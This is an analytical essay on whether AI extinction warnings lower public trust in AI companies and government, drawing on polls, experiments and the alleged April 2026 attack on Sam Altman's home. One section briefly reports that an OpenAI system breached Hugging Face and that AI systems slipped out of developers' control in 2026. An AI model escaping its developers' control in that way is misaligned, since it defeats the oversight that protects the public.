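It is hard to say how many more failures there would have been without the Y2K repairs. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few problems, and concluded that much of the money had been wasted. Defenders of the repairs reply that the unprepared often used software that its makers had already fixed, and depended less on computers. Both sides can explain why so little went wrong, so a sceptic cannot tell from the outcome alone whom to trust.

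OpenAI faced a small version of this problem in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive material on a large scale. It released the full program that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics had accused the company of seeking publicity, and the absence of obvious harm seemed to prove them right. But the delay had given researchers months to study weaker versions, and OpenAI could say that its caution had done little harm.

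If AI companies succeed in making advanced AI safe, the public may remember their extinction warnings as a false alarm, as it remembers the Year 2000 bug. Engineers in the 1990s could at least show doubters that the bug was real by setting a computer's clock forward, watching a program fail, then repairing it and running it again. AI companies could publish failures they caught in testing, but a sceptic can reply that a model that misbehaved in a test is a long way from one that ends humanity.

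### Why an extinction warning is unlike a weather forecast

Extinction warnings are harder to check than tornado warnings, which forecasters issue often and for a specific county and time. An extinction warning usually has no date, and the event could happen only once. As long as anyone is alive to judge the warning, extinction hasn't happened, so the warning is either premature or wrong.

A period without a catastrophe should change a careful person's view of a company's warning very little. Suppose a company warns that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing catastrophe within ten years, and a woman thinks it equally likely that the company is right and that AI poses no danger. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, her estimate of the chance that the company was right should fall only from 50% to 47% (0.9 ÷ 1.9), because that outcome was likely either way. If the company had instead given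 twenty separate warnings, each with a one-in-ten chance of coming true, and none had, she should put its chance of being right at about 11%. Forecasters can earn or lose a reputation over many forecasts, but extinction warnings cannot be tested repeatedly.

Price's example of the Space Shuttle shows how a good safety record can mislead. NASA managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the risk at about one in 100. The shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger exploded in January 1986. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79%, so anyone judging by the record in 1985 would have thought the engineers alarmist.

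Price concludes that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they treat many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because sending home a patient with a real one would be worse. But this is a rule for how people should treat warnings, and even a public that accepted it could tire of hearing about a catastrophe that never arrives.

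Companies risk more credibility when they make predictions with dates. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, recalls that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within a year to 18 months. People will be able to check that prediction against what happens in their own offices. If it proves wrong, they may also discount what AI executives say about extinction, although a forecaster can easily be wrong about jobs and right about extinction, or the reverse.

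Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made a similar complaint in April 2026, when he told the San Francisco Standard that people had predicted extreme things that "haven't come to fruition". This is a fair criticism of predictions whose deadlines have passed, but it hardly applies to warnings about technology that nobody has built yet. But Lehane spoke after an attack on OpenAI, and his main concern was what such predictions might lead people to do.

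### The dispute of April 2026

According to an FBI affidavit in Villalobos (2026), *Criminal Complaint*, a 20-year-old Texan threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses Altman owned in San Francisco before dawn on 10 April. It set fire to the top of a gate and injured nobody. About 90 minutes later, the affidavit alleges, he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police say they found him with kerosene and a document with a section headed "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction".

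The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says the document also called for killing the heads of AI companies. Newsday (2026) reports that the defendant pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and that a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. The charges and the account of his motives are allegations.

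Several people blamed the attack on rhetoric about Altman or AI. Hours after it, Altman suggested that a critical magazine profile of him had led to the attack, a claim Mother Jones (2026) called unsubstantiated. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the accused man's online posts and, according to NonZero Newsletter, saw "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric".

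Lehane told the Standard that "some of the conversation out there is not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas have consequences. He criticized two extremes: people who promise a life of painting watercolours in beachside homes, and those he called doomers, who he said have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He wanted companies to explain better why AI would be good for people and their families.

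Someone who believes that a few named executives are about to kill his family may decide that violence against them is self-defence. People who say such things to millions should expect a few listeners to be unstable. They can make clear that they oppose violence and that no single executive's death would stop AI.

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, condemned the attack and denied any responsibility. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said the suspect had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on AI risk, condemned the attack in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against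 Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

PauseAI argued that protests and petitions give frightened people something peaceful to do, and that without them isolated and desperate individuals would act alone. This explanation serves PauseAI's interests as much as Lehane's serves OpenAI's, and neither side had much evidence. One man's alleged crime cannot show whether campaigning makes violence more or less likely. Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and almost none have attacked anyone. Not all violence over AI concerns extinction, either. Angelo mentions a shooting at the home of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data centre, and says the attacker left a sign opposing data centres.

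Other critics replied that the companies had frightened people themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that industry leaders, including Altman, had warned, like the protest groups, that AI could bring mass unemployment or mass destruction. Gizmodo complained that executives who once told everyone how frightening AI was now wanted everyone to calm down. A frightened person could have got the idea of extinction from the companies or their critics, so blaming only the critics is hard to defend.

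A company that has told the public its product could end humanity can't easily object when people draw harsh conclusions about those who make it, though Lehane could answer that saying AI might be dangerous is different from calling its builders murderers. If OpenAI asks for calmer language, some listeners will decide that it never meant its warnings, and others that it meant them but now finds them inconvenient. In September, when Altman had gone back to urging caution, about half of Americans still thought that AI leaders believed what they said. No pollster seems to have asked that question before April, so the dispute may have reduced the companies' credibility somewhat without anyone measuring it.

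## Whether fear of extinction matters beside nearer harms

Someone can believe that AI executives mean their warnings and still distrust them for another reason, such as a rising electricity bill or a son who can't find a first job. If most distrust has causes like these, changing how people talk about extinction would have little effect on trust.

A rough comparison of two polls from the autumn of 2026 suggests that fear of extinction could explain less than half of Americans' distrust of AI company leaders. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. A few weeks earlier, the Quinnipiac University Poll had found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even if everyone in the first group distrusted the leaders, 41% of Americans (74 − 33), more than half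 of those who distrust them, would do so without seeing a high risk of extinction.

The limit depends on which survey question is used to measure fear. Quinnipiac also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, and by that measure nearly everyone who distrusts AI leaders could also fear extinction. Neither figure shows why people distrust those leaders. Someone may think extinction is likely but distrust them only because they expect AI products to take their job.

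### Nearer reasons for distrust

In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, more people saw a high risk of other harms, including AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), the loss of many jobs (65%), people becoming unable to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%). Some of these overlap with existential risk, since an escaped AI agent might well hack computers, and people who can't decide anything without AI have lost some control over their future. But most people worried about hacking could just as easily have been thinking of criminals, and Quinnipiac found more concern about humans misusing AI than about autonomous agents.

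Earlier in the year, YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* had found even wider gaps. While 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development. Voters in a Fox News poll were also more pessimistic about AI's effect on privacy than on jobs. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, while 56% thought it hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped.

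Distrust also extends to companies that could hardly cause an extinction. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% of Americans in a survey by Bentley University and Gallup trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The question covered businesses in general, which would include a supermarket with a customer-service chatbot. The same survey found that nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses' use of AI had fallen from previous years, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% to 39% in a year.

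Many people think AI companies intend some of these nearer harms. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% of respondents said AI companies were trying to encourage people to use AI to replace human workers, and 78% said the companies were encouraging uses that would give them more power. Fewer said the companies were encouraging its use for scientific and medical advances (71%) or to make tasks easier (68%). Few people accuse the companies of wanting extinction, so someone who doubts their intentions is more likely to be thinking of jobs or power. CBS News also found that people who doubted government policy on AI were especially likely to expect job losses. This is one of the few published links between distrust of government and a particular fear, though it doesn't show which came first.

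Others have local concerns. About two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres, and the ABC News poll found even more opposition to building them in people's own communities. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses.

### What extinction headlines change

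Granulo and colleagues found that people who read about AI replacing workers trusted democracy less than people who read about AI creating jobs. Nobody has published a comparable result for extinction, but one large study shows how much extinction headlines change people's beliefs about AI.

Critics often say that warnings about extinction distract from harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

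The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the fourth read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the three sets would differ in content rather than tone.

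Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have. The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that some results would look significant by chance alone, so they also corrected for the number of tests.

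| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
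| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines did make AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. A quarter of a point is about 6% of the range of a five-point scale, and the change on the ten-point scale was about 3% of its range. The question also asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so people could give a higher rating because they thought AI was more powerful, without expecting it to kill anyone.

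The evidence that fear of extinction distracts people from immediate harms is weak. In the second study, people who read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, but the larger third study did not reproduce this. In the first study, headlines about extinction also increased belief in immediate harms. If an extinction warning makes people think about biased algorithms and lost jobs, it could lower their trust in AI companies for reasons that have little to do with extinction.

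Participants considered existential harm less likely than immediate harm, but they thought the two would have a similar impact if they happened. That is odd if existential harm means human extinction. Many participants may have rated both impacts near the top of the scale, or they may not have pictured the catastrophe in detail.

Hoes and Gilardi list 19 outcomes across the three studies, but none is trust in companies, regulators or government. The closest are an item on conspiracies and, in the second study, support for AI governance. An increase in conspiracy beliefs would suggest growing suspicion of people in power, while more support for governance would fit the oversight view. The article doesn't report results for either, but the data are public, so other researchers could analyse them.

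### How extinction ranks against other concerns

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages about AI would make people take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20–21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. This method, maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message as important.

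Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second-last in most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The results are therefore slightly less uniform than the abstract's claim that it was the weakest theme "across all demographics".

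The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which are campaigning and policy organisations. They want stronger regulation of AI and accept that it could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail. But they recommend the kind of campaign strategy their organisations could carry out.

Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about extinction. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the average for the mental health theme. A badly written extinction message could have lowered the extinction average in the same way.

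A ranking also cannot show how strongly people feel about a theme. A message can come last because people reject it or because they find five others slightly better. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Loss of control therefore concerns about as many people as the nearer harms do when people can express concern about everything, but it ranks lower when they have to choose.

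They suggest several reasons why extinction messages fail. One is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, although a large attempt to repeat a classic experiment on this theory found no effect. Another is that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. The second reason fits the appeal of messages about children, but people don't worry about AI mainly for themselves. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M.'s study for the website Clearer Thinking, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

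In the Clearer Thinking study, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns in October 2025 on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control, job losses and concentration of power. Superintelligence ranked 13th but still scored above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), and many of the items in the middle were too close to rank reliably. The short definition of superintelligence mentioned only potential harm to humanity, not extinction.

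People who worried about one thing tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. This makes it very hard to say how much distrust comes from extinction fear alone. If fear of extinction and fear for jobs each correlated at −0.3 with trust in AI companies, and at 0.48 with each other, each fear by itself would account for 9% of the variation in trust, and both together for 12%. About 3% would be unique to fear of extinction, and about 6% would be shared by the two fears. If all 16 concerns had the same correlations, the share unique to any one of them would be less than 0.1%.

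The general factor may partly reflect temperament. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, reports a study of 402 Americans. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", but lonelier and more neurotic people had less favourable views of AI's large-scale impact (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). If such people also trust institutions less, their personalities could explain some of the connection between fear and distrust.

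Despite its title, the study measured agreement with statements rather than participants' estimates of the probability of doom. Guingrich and Graziano collected the answers in June 2023, long before the study's publication in 2026.

### Whether the summer of 2026 changed the ranking

All of these studies were done before the summer of 2026, when warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news. People who dismissed extinction as science fiction in 2025 may no longer do so, and headlines that had a small effect in 2024 might have a larger one now that readers can connect them with real events.

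Some evidence suggests that Americans have become more likely to think of AI as an extinction risk. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of such risks, asks Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who named AI without prompting rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025, and then to 34% after the summer of 2026. Each survey had 300 people, so the latest rise could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. The group calls its method rough and says some participants did not take the questions seriously.

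The usual reply is that people can hold a fear without feeling it strongly. In The Argument's poll, far more voters thought extinction likely than ranked AI among their top issues. But that poll ended on 3 June, so it can't show how strongly people felt after the summer.

The autumn polls are better evidence, and they show less change than one might expect. Extinction was still the risk that the fewest people rated as high in the ABC News poll in October. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. The AP-NORC poll gives more support to the objection. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about as many people wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control as protecting workers. Loss of control can therefore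 match jobs as a government priority even if extinction does not.

A weakly felt fear could still lower trust. People need to feel strongly to attend a protest or change their vote, but telling a pollster that they distrust AI executives takes little effort. A petition about extinction could therefore attract few signatures even if fear of extinction makes people think worse of AI companies.

Trends in trust offer little sign so far that awareness of extinction risk erodes trust in government regulation of AI. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of respondents who named AI as an extinction risk in the Observatory's surveys doubled from 12% to 24%. RealClearPolling reports that confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI fell only from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026. If the effect were strong, confidence should probably have fallen further. But the change of president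 raised Republicans' confidence and lowered Democrats', which could have hidden an effect of fear.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to read about extinction, job losses or a neutral topic, then asking them to rate their trust in AI companies, the AI regulator, the government and university scientists. If the erosion view is right, the extinction text would lower trust in the companies, the regulator and the government. Under the oversight view, it would lower trust in the companies but raise trust in the regulator or the scientists.

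The two AI texts would have to match in everything except the harm, including their length, the kind of expert and the degree of certainty. If the article on jobs blamed greedy employers and the one on extinction blamed nobody, the researchers would be comparing blame rather than fear. Participants would also rate both dangers afterward, to show whether the extinction text had made them more afraid of losing their jobs.

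The effect on trust would probably be small. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines raised ratings by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations, assuming a typical standard deviation of 1.2 points. If fear alone produced the −0.39 correlation that Bullock and colleagues found between perceived risk and trust in AI companies, the headlines would lower trust by about 0.08 standard deviations (0.2 × 0.39). A warning could have a larger effect if it also made the companies look reckless, or a smaller one if distrust usually comes before fear. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust, while people's existing attitudes mattered more.

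Each group needs about 2 × (2.50 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² people, where *d* is the difference in trust in standard deviations. The 2.50 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5% across all four institutions, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Also asking about trust a week or two before the experiment would roughly halve the number of people needed if their earlier and later answers correlated at 0.7.

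| Difference in trust, in standard deviations | Approximate difference on a seven-point scale | Total for three groups | Total if researchers also measured trust beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.37 points | 1,700 | 900 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 points | 6,700 | 3,400 |
| 0.08 | 0.15 points | 10,500 | 5,300 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 points | 26,800 | 13,600 |

An experiment with about 5,300 people would be only slightly larger than Hoes and Gilardi's third study. If it found no effect at all, it could rule out a fall in trust of more than about 0.05 standard deviations.

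Comparing the effects of the texts on extinction and job losses would take more participants. If the text on jobs lowered trust by 0.13 standard deviations and the text on extinction lowered it by 0.08, the difference would be only 0.05, and detecting it would require the largest sample in the table. A smaller study might find a significant effect for jobs but not for extinction, and readers might wrongly conclude that only jobs matter.

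The participants would also have to resemble the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 50% on average. Many people in such a group may already have lost any trust that an extinction warning could take away.

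A polling company could use its next survey to test, at almost no extra cost, whether thinking about extinction lowers trust in AI companies. It could ask half the sample about extinction before asking about trust, and the other half afterward. Lower trust among those asked about extinction first would show that thinking about it lowers trust, at least for the moment. The test would not measure the effect of fears people already had.

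## What happened to trust during the AI safety scares of 2026

In the second half of 2026, Americans heard that AI systems had slipped out of their developers' control and that some of those developers wanted to slow down. Pollsters had asked the public about AI that spring and repeated a few of the questions in the autumn. Comparing the answers is weaker evidence than an experiment, because everyone heard the news at once and much else happened in the same months. But if fear quickly erodes trust, the later answers should show less trust than the earlier ones.

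### July to November

In July the public learned that an OpenAI system had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) describes this as the first in a wave of revelations that lasted into the autumn. On 14 September, *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch and Martínez, 2026) reported that industry leaders seemed ready to slow down after a string of security incidents and a high-profile resignation.

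The executives disagreed about slowing down. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI committed to this. Sam Altman supported a slower pace but said progress would still be rapid, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

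On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in safety tests. The next day, President Trump announced that the heads of leading AI companies had agreed to a voluntary safety accord. In the November midterm elections, Democrats won control of Congress, and Pandey reports that people voted against data centres in 40 of 41 cases.

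Almost all the polls that repeat an earlier question date from September or earlier. They can show how people reacted to the breach and perhaps to the executives' warnings, but not to the accord or the elections.

### How large a change a poll can detect

Two polls will give slightly different results even if nobody has changed their mind, because they sample different people. Suppose each poll samples 1,200 people and the true figure is near 50%. The standard error of each result, which measures its typical sampling error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,200), or 1.44 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between them is 1.44 × √2, or 2.04 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.0 points, and chance alone would produce a larger gap about one time in 20.

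Real polls are less precise, because pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that rarely answer. The design effect, which measures this loss of precision, was 1.67 in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That would widen the 4.0-point margin to 5.2 points (4.0 × √1.67).

The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points after weighting. If its September poll was about as precise, the margin of error for a change between the two is about 4.7 points (3.3 × √2).

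### Whether people grew more afraid

The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. With a margin of error of 4.7 points, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about three. The summer's news therefore can't have caused a large rise in this pessimism unless something else lowered it at the same time.

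The large rise came before Americans heard of the Hugging Face breach. Quinnipiac University polls found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

However, a question about daily life is a poor measure of existential fear. Someone could come to believe that AI might kill everyone and still find that it saves them an hour a day at work. Quinnipiac's September question about human survival would be a better measure, but the March results include no comparable question. In March, 80% were concerned about AI in general, and in September, 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival. This difference doesn't show that fear fell, because the second question describes a much worse outcome. The share who were very concerned was 38% both times.

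Other surveys do suggest that fear of extinction grew. In the Existential Risk Observatory's small surveys, more Americans named AI as a possible cause of extinction after the summer than in December 2025. YouGov reported that concerns about AI were "rising quickly" in its poll of 18–21 September. But this trend also began before the scares. YouGov had already found that the shares of Americans who worried about AI ending the human race and who expected it to affect society negatively had both risen since March 2025 by later that year.

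YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the September warnings. No British pollster seems to have asked the same question about trust in AI companies before July and again after the warnings, so there is no way to tell whether trust fell as worry rose.

The Annenberg survey gives the clearest picture of opinion just before the scares because it was a panel survey, which questions the same people again and so measures change more precisely than comparing two separate samples. Of the 1,330 adults who took part in February and March, 1,241 answered again between 16 June and 19 July. Among these people, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 1.4 points, and the true change was probably between a fall of 5.1 points and a rise of 2.3.

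Among the same people, however, opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 points. In the full samples, it rose in every age group, and most among people aged 65 and over, from 41% to 57%. Opinion on an AI issue can evidently shift in four months, so the short gap between surveys alone doesn't explain why the other answers stayed steady.

The table compares the repeated questions. The one about President Trump comes from UMass Poll, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The Annenberg figures are for the full samples.

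| Pollster | Answer | Earlier | Later | Change in points | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 | No |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% (February–March 2026) | 39.5% (June–July 2026) | −2.4 | No |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% (February–March 2026) | 67.9% (June–July 2026) | +2.5 | No |
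| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centres nearby | 48.9% (February–March 2026) | 60.6% (June–July 2026) | +11.8 | Yes |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | +2 | Probably not |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | +8 | Probably |
| Gallup | Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) | −4 | Unclear |
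| UMass Poll | Trump has handled AI poorly | 50% (March 2026) | 57% (September 2026) | +7 | Probably |

Only the Quinnipiac and UMass comparisons clearly run from before the July breach to after it. Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June.

### Trust in AI and its makers

No pollster seems to have measured trust in the leaders of AI companies both before and after the scares. Quinnipiac asked about them in September, but its March results include no such question. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a November Pew survey in which 33% had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interest, a smaller share than for any other group Pew asked about. It gives no earlier figure.

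Quinnipiac found 24% with at least some trust in September and Pew found 33% in November, but the nine-point difference doesn't show that trust recovered. The pollsters asked different questions, and "tech leaders" could include people who run phone makers or online shops.

The closest thing to trend data is Gallup's question about whether businesses use AI responsibly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes the drop in trust from 31% to 27% as "not a large decline", and trust was still somewhat higher than in 2023 or 2024. The share who thought AI did more harm than good was 39%, compared with 40% in 2023. Some or all of the change since 2025 may have happened before July.

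Distrust of the people promoting AI was widespread before the September warnings. On 20 August, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that surveys in Europe and America had found distrust of tech executives as well as of the technology.

Trust in AI itself seems to have been steadier than opinions about its effects. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, much the same as in April 2025, although expectations of harm had risen by 11 points over the same period. YouGov (2026) found in a survey ending on 2 April that trust depended heavily on the task: 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, and 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions. If a repeat survey found that trust had fallen for ethical decisions but not for information, that would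 suggest the scares had damaged trust in AI's judgement but not in the information it provides.

The September news could also have lowered some people's trust in companies and raised others'. A report of an escaped agent makes a developer look careless, but an executive who gives outside evaluators access may look more responsible than before. If both happened, an average would not show either change.

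### Trust in what the government says

Trust in government fell. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked Americans how much they trusted federal information on several subjects and compared the answers with those from 2024.

| Subject of federal information | High trust, 2024 | High trust, 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 26% | 18% | −8 |
| Health care | 26% | 16% | −10 |
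| Jobs and unemployment | 25% | 15% | −10 |
| Elections and politics | 22% | 13% | −9 |
| Environment | 21% | 12% | −9 |
| Abortion | 21% | 11% | −10 |

"High trust" means respondents answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit". The 2026 survey included 1,036 adults and had a margin of error of 4.1 points. If the 2024 survey was equally precise, the margin of error for a change in percentages near 20% is about 4.6 points, so none of these falls is likely to be due to chance.

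AI is a poor explanation for them. The interviews took place between 29 July and 10 August, after news of the Hugging Face breach but a month before the executives' warnings. Fear of a rogue AI agent might make someone doubt what officials say about technology, but it gives them little reason to doubt what officials say about abortion.

The differences between parties are even harder to attribute to AI. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies fell from 72% to 41%, while among Republicans it rose from 26% to 49%. Fear of AI could explain this only if it had made Republicans much more trusting. A change of president explains both changes. It can also produce an overall fall, because Democrats lost more trust than Republicans gained. If the parties were equally large, the combined share would have fallen by four points.

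*Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) describes the same reversal under President Biden, when Republicans became more mistrustful and Democrats less so. It also points to the thousands of federal employees, including many statisticians, who had lost or left their jobs since 2025, and to the administration's changes to longstanding health advice over the same period. A Republican interviewee said the president's renaming of Lake Ontario had made him question the administration's priorities.

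Party loyalty can't fully explain the distrust, since about six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents alike had little or no trust in federal information on vaccination. Radcliffe and Burton (2026), in *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks*, note that only 27% of respondents had high trust in public broadcasting, the most trusted source in the survey.

AP-NORC found that confidence in AI-generated information had improved somewhat since 2024, and that daily use of chatbots had risen from 6% to 11%. About half of adults still had little or no confidence in information from AI. The improvement suggests that fear of AI was not undermining trust in government information, since that fear would probably have lowered confidence in AI too.

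AI could still reduce trust somewhat for reasons unrelated to extinction. In the same survey, 34% thought AI would make it harder to know what information about the government is true, and 22% thought it would make it easier. For example, a voter who has seen a convincing fake video of a minister may start to doubt real ones.

UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) is more relevant because it covers the government's record on AI. It found that 57% thought Trump had handled AI poorly, seven points more than in March. If the March poll also had 1,000 respondents and lost as much precision to weighting as Annenberg's survey, the margin of error for the change is 5.7 points, so the rise is probably real, as the erosion view predicts. But people who turn against a president for other reasons tend to rate him lower on everything, so a fairer test would compare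 this rise with changes in his ratings on immigration or the economy.

### Fear among liberals and conservatives

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry that AI would end humanity (45% vs. 42%), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were worried, compared with 44% of conservatives.

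This provides the earlier comparison that the distrust-first view needed, and liberals' fear has risen relative to conservatives', as that view predicts. The erosion view explains this change less well. Conservatives could read the same warnings as liberals, so if the warnings alone had driven the change, conservatives' fear should have risen too.

The distrust-first view explains only half of the pattern, though. If it were right, conservatives should have become less afraid as Republicans' trust in federal information rose by 23 points, but conservatives' fear hardly changed. AI news may have raised everyone's fear by nine points, while the change of president raised liberals' fear by another ten and lowered conservatives' by ten. That would produce exactly the changes YouGov found. A simpler explanation would also fit, which is that liberals turned against AI because its most prominent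 executives had grown close to Trump. YouGov's figures are three years apart and can't separate these explanations, and Democrats are not quite the same people as liberals.

### Other causes

A cause has to come before its effect, which rules out several explanations for what the September polls found.

Fear of job losses rose early enough to help explain the fall in trust. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, as expectations of harm also rose. A CBS News poll in May suggests a steadier trend, with a majority expecting job losses "as was true over the past year". Gallup's results by age support the idea that job fears affect trust. Among adults under 30, the share who expected AI to reduce jobs rose by 13 points in a year, while trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% and the share with no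 trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Young adults were looking for their first jobs while employers talked about automating those jobs, which is a more obvious reason for their distrust than extinction, which threatens people of every age.

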